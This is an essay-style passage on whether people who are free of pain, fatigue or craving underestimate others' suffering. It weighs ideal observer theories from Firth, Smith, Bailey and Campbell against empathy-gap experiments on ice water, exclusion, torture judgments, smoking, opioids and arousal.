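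### Why Firth wanted imagination as well as facts

Roderick Firth gave his ideal observer "extraordinary powers of imagination", even though it already knows every non-moral fact. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, a doctoral dissertation (Campbell, 2018), quotes Firth's explanation that moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination. According to Firth, some of them think we fail to treat strangers like brothers because we can't imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a brother's. He therefore wanted an observer who could picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, "just as vividly as he would if he were actually perceiving them all".

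Firth said little more than this, and Campbell tries to fill in the reasoning. I know that cruelty is unpleasant for me. When I imagine other people's experiences, I notice that cruelty is unpleasant for them too. I am no more important than they are, so their suffering should count as much as mine. But imagination supplies only the second of these steps. Someone could imagine other people's pain perfectly and not care about it, and a vindictive person could use what he imagined to hurt them more effectively.

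Firth considered requiring the observer to feel love and compassion but decided against it. He thought they help a judge only because knowledge and disinterestedness tend to come with them, and his observer already has both. On Firth's view, then, the official ought to imagine the detainee's second night vividly, but she doesn't have to feel sorry for him.

### Smith on sharing a feeling

Adam Smith asked more of a judge than Firth did. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith argues that imagining ourselves in the place of a brother "upon the rack" not only gives us an idea of his suffering but makes us feel some of it. We begin to "tremble and shudder", and what we feel is weaker than his agony but "not altogether unlike" it. The more vividly we imagine his agony, the more strongly we feel it.

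In Smith's account, the spectator then uses this feeling to judge the other person's. Smith wrote that approving of someone's grief as suited to its cause is the same as noticing that we fully share it. If we can't share it, we think it excessive. "I judge of your sight by my sight", he wrote, and of your resentment by my resentment, and he thought there was no other way to judge. So for Smith, a better source of information could not replace fellow feeling, because judging whether a person's distress is fitting consists in comparing it with one's own feeling.

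Smith made one large exception. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and we learn that his father has just died. We may be too busy to feel much, but we still approve of his grief, because we know from experience that we would share it if we stopped to picture his situation. Smith called this "conditional sympathy", and thought that general rules drawn from experience could correct our judgment when we happen to feel little. An unmoved judge can therefore judge well if she has sympathised in similar cases before. This is little help to the official if she has never properly sympathised with anyone's exhaustion.

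Smith also knew that spectators can feel things the other person does not. We pity a man who has lost his reason, although he "laughs and sings". A mother listening to her sick baby adds her own fears for the future to its suffering, but the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. We even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave. Smith didn't think these cases discredited sympathy, but they are a problem for anyone who values sympathy for its accuracy.

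### Understanding why someone feels as he does

The philosopher Olivia Bailey instead values empathy for what she calls humane understanding, a direct grasp of "the intelligibility of others' emotions". In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), she describes empathy as emotionally charged imaginative perspective-taking and argues that only empathy can give us this understanding. Someone might know that a man is afraid, and how afraid he is, without seeing why his fear makes sense. Bailey thinks that person has to take up his perspective with some feeling to see why it makes sense.

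Loewenstein's report on victims of Stalin's terror helps to explain why this might matter. The victims had lost the sense that giving in was understandable, and further facts might not have helped much, because they already knew what had happened to them. An official with a correct figure for the fortieth hour could likewise know that the detainee had suffered badly and still be baffled that he confessed.

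It is less clear that humane understanding extends to purely bodily states. An outsider can see what makes fear reasonable because fear is about something, but sleepiness isn't about anything, and it seems odd to call it reasonable or unreasonable. Bailey's argument may therefore apply better to the detainee's fear of his interrogators than to his need for sleep. In a blog post, *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist’s imagination*, she herself starts from Smith and asks how far this kind of imagining can reach.

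### Caring without imagining

Campbell thinks an ideal observer can do without vivid imagination. His ideal observer knows the relevant facts, reasons well and cares impartially about the welfare of every conscious creature. He suggests that imagination helps ordinary people mainly by leading them to care. Someone who gives money to distant strangers may have pictured a life without clean water. But once people care, they can go on caring without picturing anything. A friend of Campbell's loathes beetroot but buys him beetroot chips because he likes them, and may never have imagined enjoying one.

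This example is more convincing about motives than about measurement. The friend only needs to know that Campbell likes the chips, and could learn this by watching him eat them. The official needs to know how bad a state is compared with other things that matter. Campbell answers that facts about welfare are physical facts, which we could learn from a completed neuroscience without having the experience ourselves. But scientists would first have to work out which brain activity goes with which degree of suffering, and it is hard to see how they could begin without asking people who were suffering. So somebody has to have felt the pain, though it needn't be the judge.

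Campbell's view also avoids the philosopher Connie Rosati's objection to highly idealised observers. She argued that everyone lives within a particular psychological perspective, and that we have no good reason to think one privileged perspective allows an accurate assessment of experiences that belong to all the others. A mind that imagines starving and being full at the same moment, both at full force, is hard to make sense of, but a mind that merely knows how badly off the starving man is and how well off the full one is seems much less mysterious. Campbell allows that caring may take some imagination, but far less than Firth required.

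### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that feeling with others often makes moral decisions worse. By empathy he meant feeling what we believe someone else is feeling, and he did not object to kindness or to working out what other people think and feel. He compared empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, usually someone close to us, similar to us or appealing, and leaves out everyone else. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand victims than about one. Bloom preferred "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and then reasoning about how to improve it.

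One of his main examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants learned about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. Those asked to imagine how she felt were more willing to move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more.

These participants may have imagined Sheri's feelings quite accurately, but they made the mistake of leaving out the other children. So the experiment is no evidence against Firth, whose observer would imagine every child on the list equally vividly. Firth could accept everything Bloom wrote about human beings. The experiment is a much better objection to letting human judges rely on what they feel. The experiment with the lost hiker supports the same objection, because thirsty readers projected their thirst mostly onto a hiker who shared their politics.

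Loewenstein worried that comfortable people feel too little for someone who is suffering, whereas Bloom worried that they feel too much for one person compared with others. The same official could make both mistakes. A photograph of a bombing victim might move her deeply, while a man her colleagues are depriving of sleep might hardly move her.

Rational compassion doesn't prevent people from underestimating pain. Anyone who weighs harms and benefits has to decide how much weight to give to pain. If she does so by imagining herself in the sufferer's place while she is comfortable, she may give it too little weight and reach the wrong answer, even if her reasoning is otherwise flawless.

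### An adviser without feelings

Giubilini and Savulescu would have software do much of this reasoning. Their artificial moral advisor would lack even love and compassion. They accept that people depend on emotions to make moral judgments, but they think software could do some of the same work better. Emotions often serve as a shortcut when people have no time to calculate, and they draw attention to what matters, but they do both unreliably. Disgust, for instance, can alert people to antisocial behaviour, but people who are easily disgusted are also more likely to condemn homosexuality. The advisor would do the full calculation and point out whatever is relevant by its user's own standards.

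Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the software could not take over everything from its user. If approving of an act is itself an emotional attitude, as followers of David Hume think, the user has to do the approving. Emotions also move people to act. Some people with brain damage that disrupts sympathy, shame and guilt know how they ought to behave but don't behave that way. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore leave approval and motivation to the user, and suggest that the software might use personal stories or games to encourage her to empathise.

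The function that matters most for the empathy gap is telling a judge how bad someone else's suffering is, and it isn't among these. Smith thought that only a feeling formed in imagination could do this. Giubilini and Savulescu don't explain how their adviser would do it instead. They also relax Firth's demand that the observer take in every fact, because a working system needs some way to select the relevant ones. Their adviser selects them according to the user's values. Suppose the official tells the adviser that she objects to severe suffering. Its advice will then depend on whether it classes the fortieth hour awake as severe, which can't be determined from her values.

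They also propose that sensors monitor the user's own body. They cite a study that found married people with low blood sugar were more aggressive, and suggest that a device could recommend postponing an argument. This would protect people against their own hot states. If Loewenstein is right, though, an official ruling on hunger or sleeplessness needs a warning when her own readings are normal, because that is when she is likely to underestimate what others feel.

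*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the objection that a machine lacks the personal experience behind moral values. This objection is mainly about values, and Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer it because their adviser would take its values from the user. It is harder to answer if knowing how bad a pain is also requires personal experience. An official who accepted a correct verdict on trust would still lack the understanding that Bailey describes.

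### Whether any human being qualifies

The empathy gap suggests a short argument that no human being can be an ideal observer.

1. An ideal observer imagines every state at its true force.
2. People in a cold state do not imagine the corresponding hot state at its true force.
3. Everyone is in a cold state with respect to something.
4. So no human being is an ideal observer.

The third premise is needed because people are hot or cold only with respect to a particular state. Nobody feels extreme hunger, terror, heroin craving and labour pain all at once, and a person who felt most of them would hardly be dispassionate.

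Campbell would reject the first premise, since his observer does not need vivid imagination. But the argument applies just as well to human judges if we replace "imagines" with "knows", because the experiments mostly measured people's estimates, not how vividly they pictured anything. The people at the gym, for example, said whether thirst or hunger would be more unpleasant.

The second premise is too strong. The experiments compare groups, and a difference between two groups does not mean everyone in one of them is wrong. In the dancing experiment, most students who only imagined the offer said they would refuse it, and most who received the real offer did refuse. Some people may imagine hot states well. If so, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that few humans qualify.

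Even the strong conclusion would not refute the theory. As Kawall argued, an account of what makes acts right can be true even if nobody meets its standard.

A conflict between Firth's own conditions is a more serious problem for him. Smith held that the more vividly we imagine a torment, the more of it we feel. If he was right, an observer who imagined the rack at its true force would be in agony, and so would no longer be dispassionate. Firth has to say that a mind can imagine agony perfectly without feeling any. If that is impossible, not even a god could meet all his conditions, and he would have to give one up. Campbell gives up the condition about imagination, while Smith would presumably have kept it and let the observer feel something.

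The empathy gap matters more to the question of who may stand in for the ideal observer and make actual decisions. A stand-in doesn't have to be perfect, but a comfortable official who relies on her imagination may regularly err in the interrogators' favour. This is a reason to distrust her imagination, but it doesn't disqualify her from judging by other means. For instance, she might apply a rule about how long anyone may be kept awake, written by people who know more about sleeplessness.

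### When feeling less is not a mistake

Smith would not have called the whole gap a mistake. He thought a spectator, however hard he tries, will usually feel less than the sufferer, because the thought of his own safety "continually intrudes". The sufferer knows this and longs for sympathy, so he restrains his feelings to a level that others can share. Smith wrote that their feelings will never be "unisons" but may be "concords", and that this is all society needs.

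Adam Smith thought that people have least sympathy with passions that come from the body. When we read about a siege, we share the fear and grief of the starving, but we don't get hungry. Anticipating Loewenstein by more than two centuries, Smith added that a man who has just satisfied an appetite can no more enter into it than another person can. He thought we also forget pain as soon as it is over. In his view, losing a leg is generally worse than losing a mistress, but only losing a mistress makes a good tragedy. Audiences pity Philoctetes, the archer of Greek legend with a wounded foot, more for his solitude than for his injury.

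Smith also noticed that gout and toothache attract little sympathy because they aren't dangerous, and that a wound is easier to imagine than a pain with no external cause. By Smith's standards, a man who has been kept awake for two nights would get little sympathy, because his suffering is bodily, he has no wound, and he may not seem to be in danger.

From this Smith concluded that crying out in pain is "unmanly and unbecoming", and he admitted that he despised people who did it violently. This is hard to accept, because if spectators feel little when their own bodies are comfortable, it seems unfair to expect the person in pain to restrain their cries to match.

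Smith's position is easier to defend if it concerns how strongly people should express pain rather than how bad the pain is. He knew that these are different. He thought a tragedy about colic would be ridiculous, "yet no pain is more exquisite". He could evidently judge a pain to be severe without feeling much sympathy for it, though he may have been drawing on his own experience of colic.

So the official can feel less than the detainee does and still judge well. She would be a poor judge if she were as desperate as he is. But she would be wrong to treat her own mild reaction as a measure of his suffering and rule on that basis that it isn't severe. Smith's theory makes this mistake tempting, because he tells spectators to judge a passion excessive if they can't share it. His advice to sufferers adds to the problem, because he most admired the man who "under the severest tortures" doesn't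 even groan, and a detainee who behaves like that gives the official less evidence of what he is going through.

Smith was kinder to people who lose their self-control under extreme pressure. He wrote that some situations "bear so hard upon human nature" that nobody could calm his passions to a level an impartial spectator could fully share. A person in that position may deserve applause even if he falls short of perfect composure. To make this allowance for the detainee, the official would have to recognise that two nights without sleep can be such a situation.

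### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on testable facts. Psychologists can check whether people who are free of pain or craving underestimate it in others, and by how much, by comparing their estimates with what the sufferers report or do. If the errors are small, an official can trust her imagination more than Loewenstein suggests.

They can also test whether having a similar pain now, or having felt it in the past, makes people judge that pain more accurately or only makes them more concerned. If it only makes them more concerned, defenders of felt sympathy could no longer say that it makes judges more accurate, and would have to rely on the kind of understanding Bailey describes. Campbell's side would have a stronger case if people could learn how bad a state is by asking those who are in it, without feeling any of it themselves.

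It also matters whether people who know that a pain is severe, but feel nothing, give it enough weight when they decide. The evidence from the patients with brain damage suggests that knowledge alone may not make people act well. But the official only has to give a ruling, which may take less feeling than going down to the cells to let the man sleep.

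## Whether people free of pain underestimate it in others

People who are comfortable tend to rate pain lower than people who are hurting, but, as with thirst at the gym, the difference alone doesn't show who is mistaken. To find out, an experimenter has to check the estimates against something, such as what people report while the pain lasts or how much money they want before they will go through it again. Many of the experiments on pain lack such a check, so they support a weaker claim than psychologists sometimes draw from them.

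### The price of ice water

People who underestimate a pain should accept too little money to endure it. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, asked 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois how long they would hold a hand in ice water for $1, $3 or $5. The water was about 2°C, which hurts more than most people expect. Most participants first kept a hand in it for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. A control group saw the bucket and heard about the task but did not touch the water. Everyone then answered yes or no to 15 offers, which paired the three payments with times from one to nine minutes. They believed that a random draw a week later would make one of their answers binding.

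People who had felt the water accepted 4.2 offers on average, while the control group accepted 9.9. A week later, just before the draw, the researchers let everyone answer again. The control group had become more cautious but still accepted 8.1 offers, compared with 3.9 among those who had felt the water.

The two groups rated the pain almost the same, though. On the published table's seven-point scale, where lower numbers mean worse pain, people who had felt the water rated its intensity at 2.8, and the control group, who had only heard about it, expected 3.1. Yet the control group then agreed to about twice as much of it. Read and Loewenstein connect this with a finding that women who had never given birth rated labour pain as highly as mothers did. When people rate a pain, they may partly be repeating a common belief about it.

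This matters to the official, who has to apply the word "severe". She could sincerely call the fortieth hour awake severe and still treat it as something a person can put up with. The control group may have made this mistake, knowing roughly how bad the water was but giving that knowledge too little weight. Or they may have meant something milder by the same number, since nobody had told them how much pain a 3 stood for. In that case they did underestimate the pain, but their ratings didn't show it. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

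The experiment mainly compares people who had some experience of the pain with people who had none. It also isn't quite a test of the hot-cold gap, because nobody made a choice with a hand in the water. The closest it comes to comparing hot and cold states is in another part of the design, where the researchers told some participants to pay attention to the cold and led others to think they were taking a test of manual dexterity. They expected the distracted participants to be left mainly with a memory of distress, which would fade quickly. Distracted participants who chose straight after the experience accepted 2.6 offers, while those who chose a week later accepted 5.6. Among those who had paid attention to the cold, the figures were 4.7 and 3.9, and the difference was not reliable.

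The effect of the ice water faded within a week for some people, as Loewenstein's account of memory predicts, but even they remained far more cautious than the control group. The control group was small (about 15 people, judging from the test statistics), and everyone was setting a price on their own pain. To apply the result to judgments of other people, we have to assume that people judge others by first imagining themselves in the same situation, as the dual judgment model holds.

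### Blaming the person or the pain

Someone who underestimates pain or exhaustion may look for other reasons why a sufferer did badly. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006), Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld tested this with 78 students in Amsterdam. Some memorised nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes, some did so for ten, and the rest did no memory task. All of them then read about a student who had studied less than he planned to. He blamed fatigue, while his parents suggested other explanations, such as a lack of motivation.

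Participants rated the influence of fatigue from 1 to 7. They rated the influence of the student's discipline, motivation and willpower on the same scale, and the researchers averaged those three ratings.

| Time on the memory task | Influence of fatigue | Influence of character |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| 10 minutes | 4.82 | 4.44 |
| 20 minutes | 5.54 | 3.56 |

The steady rise in fatigue ratings fits the projection formula, in which the error grows with the distance between the judge's state and the sufferer's. Nordgren and his colleagues also used this rise to answer the objection that the task merely reminded people that fatigue exists, since both tired groups had that reminder. Their answer is only partly convincing, because 20 minutes of tedium is a stronger reminder than 10.

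They then repeated the experiment with 148 students and asked some of them to correct for their own state. Rested students were to judge as if they were tired, and tired students were to ignore their tiredness. The instruction made no measurable difference. Among the students asked to correct, the tired ones still rated the influence of fatigue at 5.08, against 4.05 for the rested ones. If this holds for more serious exhaustion, the official can't undo the bias just by telling herself to allow for it. The instruction may have failed because the students weren't told how much to correct.

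In a third experiment, people judged how physical pain had affected their own performance. Forty students took a memory test with one arm in water at about 5°C. On average, they recalled 5.54 digits of each 12-digit number, while a group with their arms in room-temperature water recalled 6.40. After a ten-minute break, the researchers told all 40 that they had done badly. Half of them put an arm back in the ice water while they explained their scores, and rated the influence of the cold at 5.40. The other half, who were now comfortable, rated it at 4.42, though they had felt the same cold before the break. They also put more of the blame on their own character (4.53 against 3.81) and were somewhat less satisfied with how they had done.

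The experiment doesn't establish that only the students in pain assessed pain's influence accurately, although Van Boven and colleagues describe the result that way in their 2013 chapter. Nobody can say which number from 1 to 7 corresponds to losing 0.86 of a digit, and Nordgren wrote in his thesis that the accuracy of the explanations "remains unclear".

The comfortable students may even have been closer to the truth. The researchers had told everyone that they recalled only 30% of the digits, when the average was actually about 46%. A score of 30% is 3.6 digits out of 12, or 2.8 fewer than people without pain recalled. The cold had reduced their recall by about 0.9 of a digit, so it could account for only a third of the shortfall they were trying to explain. The experiment is good evidence that people's explanations change with their own pain, but it doesn't show which group was right.

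### Exclusion from a ball game

Researchers can cause the pain of rejection more easily than serious physical pain, and they can ask the person who feels it how bad it is. Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald did this in *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (2011) with Cyberball, an online game in which a participant tosses a virtual ball with two other players who are actually a computer program. According to Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011), included participants received a third of the passes and excluded participants received a tenth.

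After the game, participants rated how unpleasant five events would be. Two were rejections, such as being turned down for a date, and the others involved disappointment, anger or fear. Excluded players rated the rejections as worse than included players did, and worse than people who had not played at all, but the groups rated the other three events alike. To check whether any unpleasant experience would have the same effect, the researchers told some included players that the game had really been a test of memory and intelligence, and that they had scored below average. These players rated the rejections as no worse than other included players did.

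The effect is therefore fairly specific, as one would expect if people are hot or cold with respect to one state at a time. But the players rated imaginary events, so we can't tell whether the excluded players exaggerated or the others underestimated.

In a further experiment, one participant played the game and received few passes while another watched. Afterwards the player reported how much it had hurt, and the observer estimated the player's answer. Observers who thought they belonged to a different team guessed too low, while the estimates of those who thought they were on the player's team did not differ significantly from the players' reports. This is some of the best evidence that people outside a painful situation underestimate it, because the researchers could compare the estimates with what the players reported.

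This result fits the theory less neatly than it seems to. The accurate and inaccurate observers had all watched the same game without playing in it. Nordgren and his colleagues think the teammates identified with the player and felt some of her pain. That may be so, but perhaps they paid more attention to her or thought it disloyal to play down her feelings. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the teammates were accurate. The result is discouraging for the official, who is unlikely to think of a detainee as a teammate.

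A week after the game, excluded players remembered a better mood than they had reported at the time, while included players remembered their mood correctly. People may fill in a forgotten mood with their usual one. That would also produce this pattern, though it is close to what projection bias means.

In the last experiment, middle-school teachers played Cyberball and then read about a boy, Roger, who bullied a girl, Anna. Teachers whom the other players had excluded thought the bullying was more painful for Anna, and they wanted harsher punishment for Roger and more support for Anna from the school. Anna is fictional, so their estimates can't be checked against her own report of pain, and no experiment could show which punishment was right.

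In Kellogg School of Management's *Understanding the 'empathy gap'* (2011), Nordgren argues that teachers and pupils can be "truly empathetic" to the effects of bullying only if they take part in exercises that simulate it. He told Kellogg Insight, more cautiously, that he didn't think everyone should induce social pain and that knowing about the bias would help. His caution seems right, because the teachers had only answered questions about a short story, and did so immediately after a game.

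Other researchers have found that exclusion makes people less responsive to others. In the experiments in *Alone but feeling no pain*, participants received a forecast, presented as diagnostic, that they would end up alone in life. They became less sensitive to physical pain and empathised less with another person. The prospect of a lifetime alone is much worse than missing a few passes in Cyberball, which may be why it numbs people while Cyberball only hurts them.

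That can't be the whole explanation, because *Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* (2021) describes a similar result with Cyberball. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain while people looked at pictures of body parts in painful or harmless situations. Early on, both included and excluded players responded differently to painful pictures than to harmless ones. At a later stage, when people process what they see more deliberately, excluded players responded less strongly to the painful pictures than included players.

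These findings conflict with those of Nordgren and his colleagues less than they appear to. The pictures showed physical pain, and Nordgren's group claimed only that being excluded makes people more sensitive to exclusion. A weaker brain response is also not the same as a lower estimate of how much something hurts. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that a painful experience makes someone a better judge of suffering in general.

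### Four studies of interrogation

The experiments closest to the official's task are those in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), by Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein. Participants read about an interrogation technique, then judged how painful it was and whether it was ethical. Some did this while feeling a mild version of the same discomfort.

Van Boven and colleagues describe studies in which people judged solitary confinement while feeling left out, sleep deprivation while tired, or exposure to cold while cold themselves. In each case, they were more likely than comfortable participants to call the technique torture and say it should be forbidden.

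These differences don't show which group was wrong. In their fourth experiment, the researchers found that the people who were not in pain had underestimated it. This is the most important of the four results, because without it a critic could say that being cold or tired had made people overestimate the pain.

But it supports a narrower conclusion than the general claim about torture. Researchers can ethically check people's estimates only against discomfort mild enough to inflict on volunteers, which rules out solitary confinement. People who underestimate a short spell of pain could still overestimate a condition that lasts for months, as healthy people seem to do with kidney dialysis.

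In their chapter, Van Boven and colleagues mistakenly credit these studies to Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, who published a different paper, on Cyberball and bullying, in the same year.

### How far to trust the torture studies

Participants who had just been made cold could easily have guessed why the researchers were asking about the use of cold in interrogation, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

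No independent replication of the four studies seems to exist, though one would be fairly easy to run. For example, *Pain as Social Glue* describes two attempts to replicate a different experiment, on whether shared pain makes people cooperate, with 153 Czech and 158 Slovak students. The researchers preregistered the Slovak study, publicly fixing their plans in advance. A similar study of torture judgments, with real discomfort to check the estimates against, would help show whether the original findings hold up.

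A larger difficulty is that the stand-ins were so mild. Being left out during an experiment is much less painful than spending weeks alone in a cell. Nordgren and his colleagues could reply that this strengthens their case, because if a little discomfort changes people's verdicts, a lot should change them more. That is plausible, but the people who expected to end up alone became less sensitive, which suggests that severe pain may have effects that mild pain doesn't.

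We also can't assume that all pains work like cold. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Visceral Pain Makes Us More Empathetic* (2026), pain from inside the body, such as stomach ache, feels worse than pain such as a burnt finger, and people also empathise with it more. ("Visceral" here refers to the internal organs, not to Loewenstein's broader category.) Adam Smith expected the opposite, since he thought a visible wound was easier to sympathise with than a pain with no external cause. A judge's errors about the pain of ice water may therefore be a poor guide to her errors about hunger cramps.

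Comfortable people could underestimate pain and still set the legal line in the right place. Suppose a rested official underestimates every severe pain by the same proportion. If she decides what counts as "severe" by comparing sleeplessness with a broken leg, she will still rank the two correctly. The bias distorts her judgment when she weighs the pain against something she doesn't underestimate, such as the value of the information, or when she understands some pains better than others. She may, for instance, recognize more easily that a broken leg is serious than that a second night without sleep is.

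In *Torture in the Eyes of the Beholder*, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein (2011) used the studies to criticise the legal standard for torture. They argued that it is unreliable, because jurisdictions interpret it very differently, and invalid, because the empathy gap and a self-serving bias distort how people apply it. The self-serving bias leads administrators to define torture more narrowly when they think their own country is under threat. They pointed out that this raises the threshold just when officials are most likely to use torture.

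Self-serving bias, rather than the empathy gap, could well explain what real officials do, including the Bush administration's denials that its techniques were torture. Alarm at those denials helped prompt the torture studies, according to the Kellogg School of Management, which quotes Nordgren calling the empathy gap "a psychological constraint that in effect encourages torture". The experiments make it reasonable to think that the gap contributes to officials' behavior, but they don't show how much, because the participants had nothing to gain from the interrogations they were judging.

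The two biases would also need different remedies. A more accurate estimate of the pain might change the mind of an official who has honestly misjudged it, but an official who wants to permit the technique will find another reason to permit it.

### Pain and a stolen drug

The torture studies suggest that people in pain judge more harshly because they have a better idea of what the victim is suffering. Another possibility is that pain makes people more sympathetic in general. Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015), in *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, tested how pain affects people's judgments of a well-known moral dilemma. A man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, because the druggist charges ten times what it cost to make, so Heinz breaks in and steals it.

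In the first of two experiments, 131 Chinese students held a hand either in icy water for as long as they could or in warm water for 90 seconds. They then rated the theft from 1 (completely immoral) to 5 (completely moral). The students in pain were more lenient, but the effect was modest (p = .03) and explained about 4% of the variation in ratings. In a second experiment with 120 students, the effect was much larger and explained about 19% of the variation.

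In half of the stories the wife had a painful cancer, and in the other half she had a fatal illness that caused no pain. If students in pain had become more lenient because they understood her pain better, the ice water should have made more difference when she was suffering, but it didn't. This is evidence against the view that pain changes moral verdicts only by correcting people's estimates of the same pain. By contrast, being excluded in Cyberball affected how players rated rejections but not how they rated other unpleasant events.

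The comparison may be flawed, however. In the published story, Heinz tells the druggist that his wife is in great pain, and no other wording appears for the version in which she feels no pain. If all the students read that line, the two versions were much more alike than the researchers intended, and we would not expect very different verdicts.

Xiao and colleagues think empathy explains the leniency. Students who had been in icy water rated themselves as more empathic, and in the second experiment the leniency was partly associated with how much they said they had tried to see things from Heinz's point of view. But these are self-reports, and nobody tested whether the students in pain understood Heinz or his wife any better. Their leniency doesn't show that they judged more accurately either, since reasonable people disagree about whether the theft was wrong.

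Pain doesn't always make people more generous. Xiao and colleagues discuss an experiment by Mancini and others in which people divided money with a partner who could reject the offer. Those the researchers had hurt with a laser made fewer fair offers, which Mancini and her colleagues took as a sign that pain makes people self-centred. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the power to make the offers may have mattered too, because people who feel powerful are less inclined to take another person's perspective. Unlike the students judging Heinz, who had no money at stake and no power over him, an official ruling on a detainee has a great deal of power over that person.

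## Whether people free of craving underestimate its force

People rarely ask whether a detainee is to blame for being tired, but they often ask whether someone with an addiction is to blame for a relapse. Their answer may depend on how strong they think the craving was. A court, employer or relative who underestimates the craving may therefore condemn the person too readily, as well as sympathise too little.

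In most of the research, including the main studies of smoking, opioids and sexual arousal, people made predictions about themselves. Those studies bear on judgments of others only if the dual judgment model is right. But in three experiments on hunger and tiredness, Nordgren and his colleagues asked people to judge somebody else.

### Five minutes without a cigarette

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette and colleagues (2008) tested whether smokers who aren't craving a cigarette can predict how much they will want one later. They divided 98 smokers into three groups. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trouble Quitting?*, the hot group went without cigarettes for 12 hours and then held a lit one without smoking it, while the cold group smoked up to the start of the session.

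Both groups then named the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking for five minutes at a second session. By then everyone would have gone 12 hours without a cigarette and would again be holding a lit one. At that session, the smokers could change their price. Nearly half of the cold group raised it, compared with a quarter of the hot group. A third group attended only the second session, which showed what craving smokers asked for if they had not already named a price.

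The smokers' own later prices provide a check that many of the pain experiments lacked, so this is fairly good evidence of a cold-to-hot gap. But a quarter of the hot group also raised their price, although they were craving both times. Some people probably ask for more whenever they get a second chance. More than half of the cold group did not raise their price, so many smokers may predict their cravings reasonably well.

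Loewenstein, who worked on the study, doubted that people who have never smoked can appreciate craving if smokers can't appreciate their own when it is absent. His doubt is reasonable, but the experiment included only smokers. People who have never smoked may get their idea of craving from health warnings and from watching relatives fail to quit, and they could even overestimate how hard it is to quit.

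Smokers also seem too optimistic over longer periods. Nordgren describes a study by Lynch and Bonnie of high-school students who smoked. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% expected to be smoking in five years, but 43% were. Of those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be smoking, but more than 70% were. The figures don't separate students who were craving from those who had just smoked, so ordinary optimism could also explain the errors.

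In an experiment with 69 smokers, Nordgren and his colleagues did compare the two states. Smokers who had gone at least two hours without a cigarette and then watched a film of people smoking rated their confidence that they could quit at 3.04 out of 7, compared with 3.86 among those who had just smoked. The craving smokers also agreed less strongly that they would be non-smokers in three years (4.46 against 5.27). We don't know which group was more realistic, because the experiment didn't follow them afterwards. If the craving smokers were, their realism may not have helped them, since people who doubt that they can quit may not try.

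### An extra dose in five days

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which Loewenstein and his colleagues followed 13 people with opioid addictions for eight weeks while they took buprenorphine, a heroin substitute that holds off withdrawal. To measure how much the participants valued a future dose, the researchers had them make real choices between an extra dose and various sums of money. Participants would receive what they chose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

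The median participant valued the extra dose at $60 just before a dose, when they were craving, and at $35 just after one. Impatience can't easily explain the difference, because the money and the extra dose would arrive on the same day. Craving participants valued an extra dose they could have immediately at $75.

These prices give another rough estimate of α in the projection formula. If a dose is truly worth $60 to someone who is craving, and an extra dose is worth nothing to someone who has just had one, α is about 0.4. If the extra dose is worth something, α is higher. But the prices are medians from only 13 people.

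Van Boven and colleagues credit a similar result to Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*. The main experiment in that paper was a different one, though. The participants made imaginary choices between a smaller amount of heroin or money now and a larger amount later, and the researchers fitted their answers to the formula

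V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth now, and k measures how steeply its value falls with delay. With a k of 0.1 per month, $1,000 in ten months is worth $500 today. With a k of 0.2, it is worth $333. Participants had a higher k for both heroin and money when they were due a dose than after taking one, so mild withdrawal made them care less about the future in general. This is evidence of how craving affects people, but it doesn't show that they fail to foresee the effect.

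The two papers have the same six authors, and both describe 13 people taking buprenorphine for eight weeks, so they may well describe the same patients. Giordano and colleagues also report that another 13 people dropped out or had to leave because they had not stayed off other opioids. The patients who remained had managed to abstain, and may not have been typical in how well they predicted their cravings.

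### Answers given while aroused

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, asked 35 male students at Berkeley how they would behave in various sexual situations. The men took a laptop home and answered in their normal state, while masturbating to erotic pictures, or in both states. The main comparison used the 24 men who answered in both. They answered on a scale from 0 (no) through 50 (possibly) to 100 (yes).

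| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying after your date says "no"? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you slip a woman a drug to improve your chance of sex? | 5 | 26 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |

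Arousal changed what the men said they would do but not what they knew about the risk of pregnancy. In the ice-water experiment, too, people's choices differed much more than their ratings did. Twelve of the men answered a third time after calming down, and their answers were indistinguishable from those they gave before they were aroused.

Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge that they did not observe the men's behaviour, so they can't say whether the men predicted it more accurately when aroused. Arousal may also have made the men more willing to admit to things. They argue that if it had, the most embarrassing questions would have shown the largest effect, and they did not.

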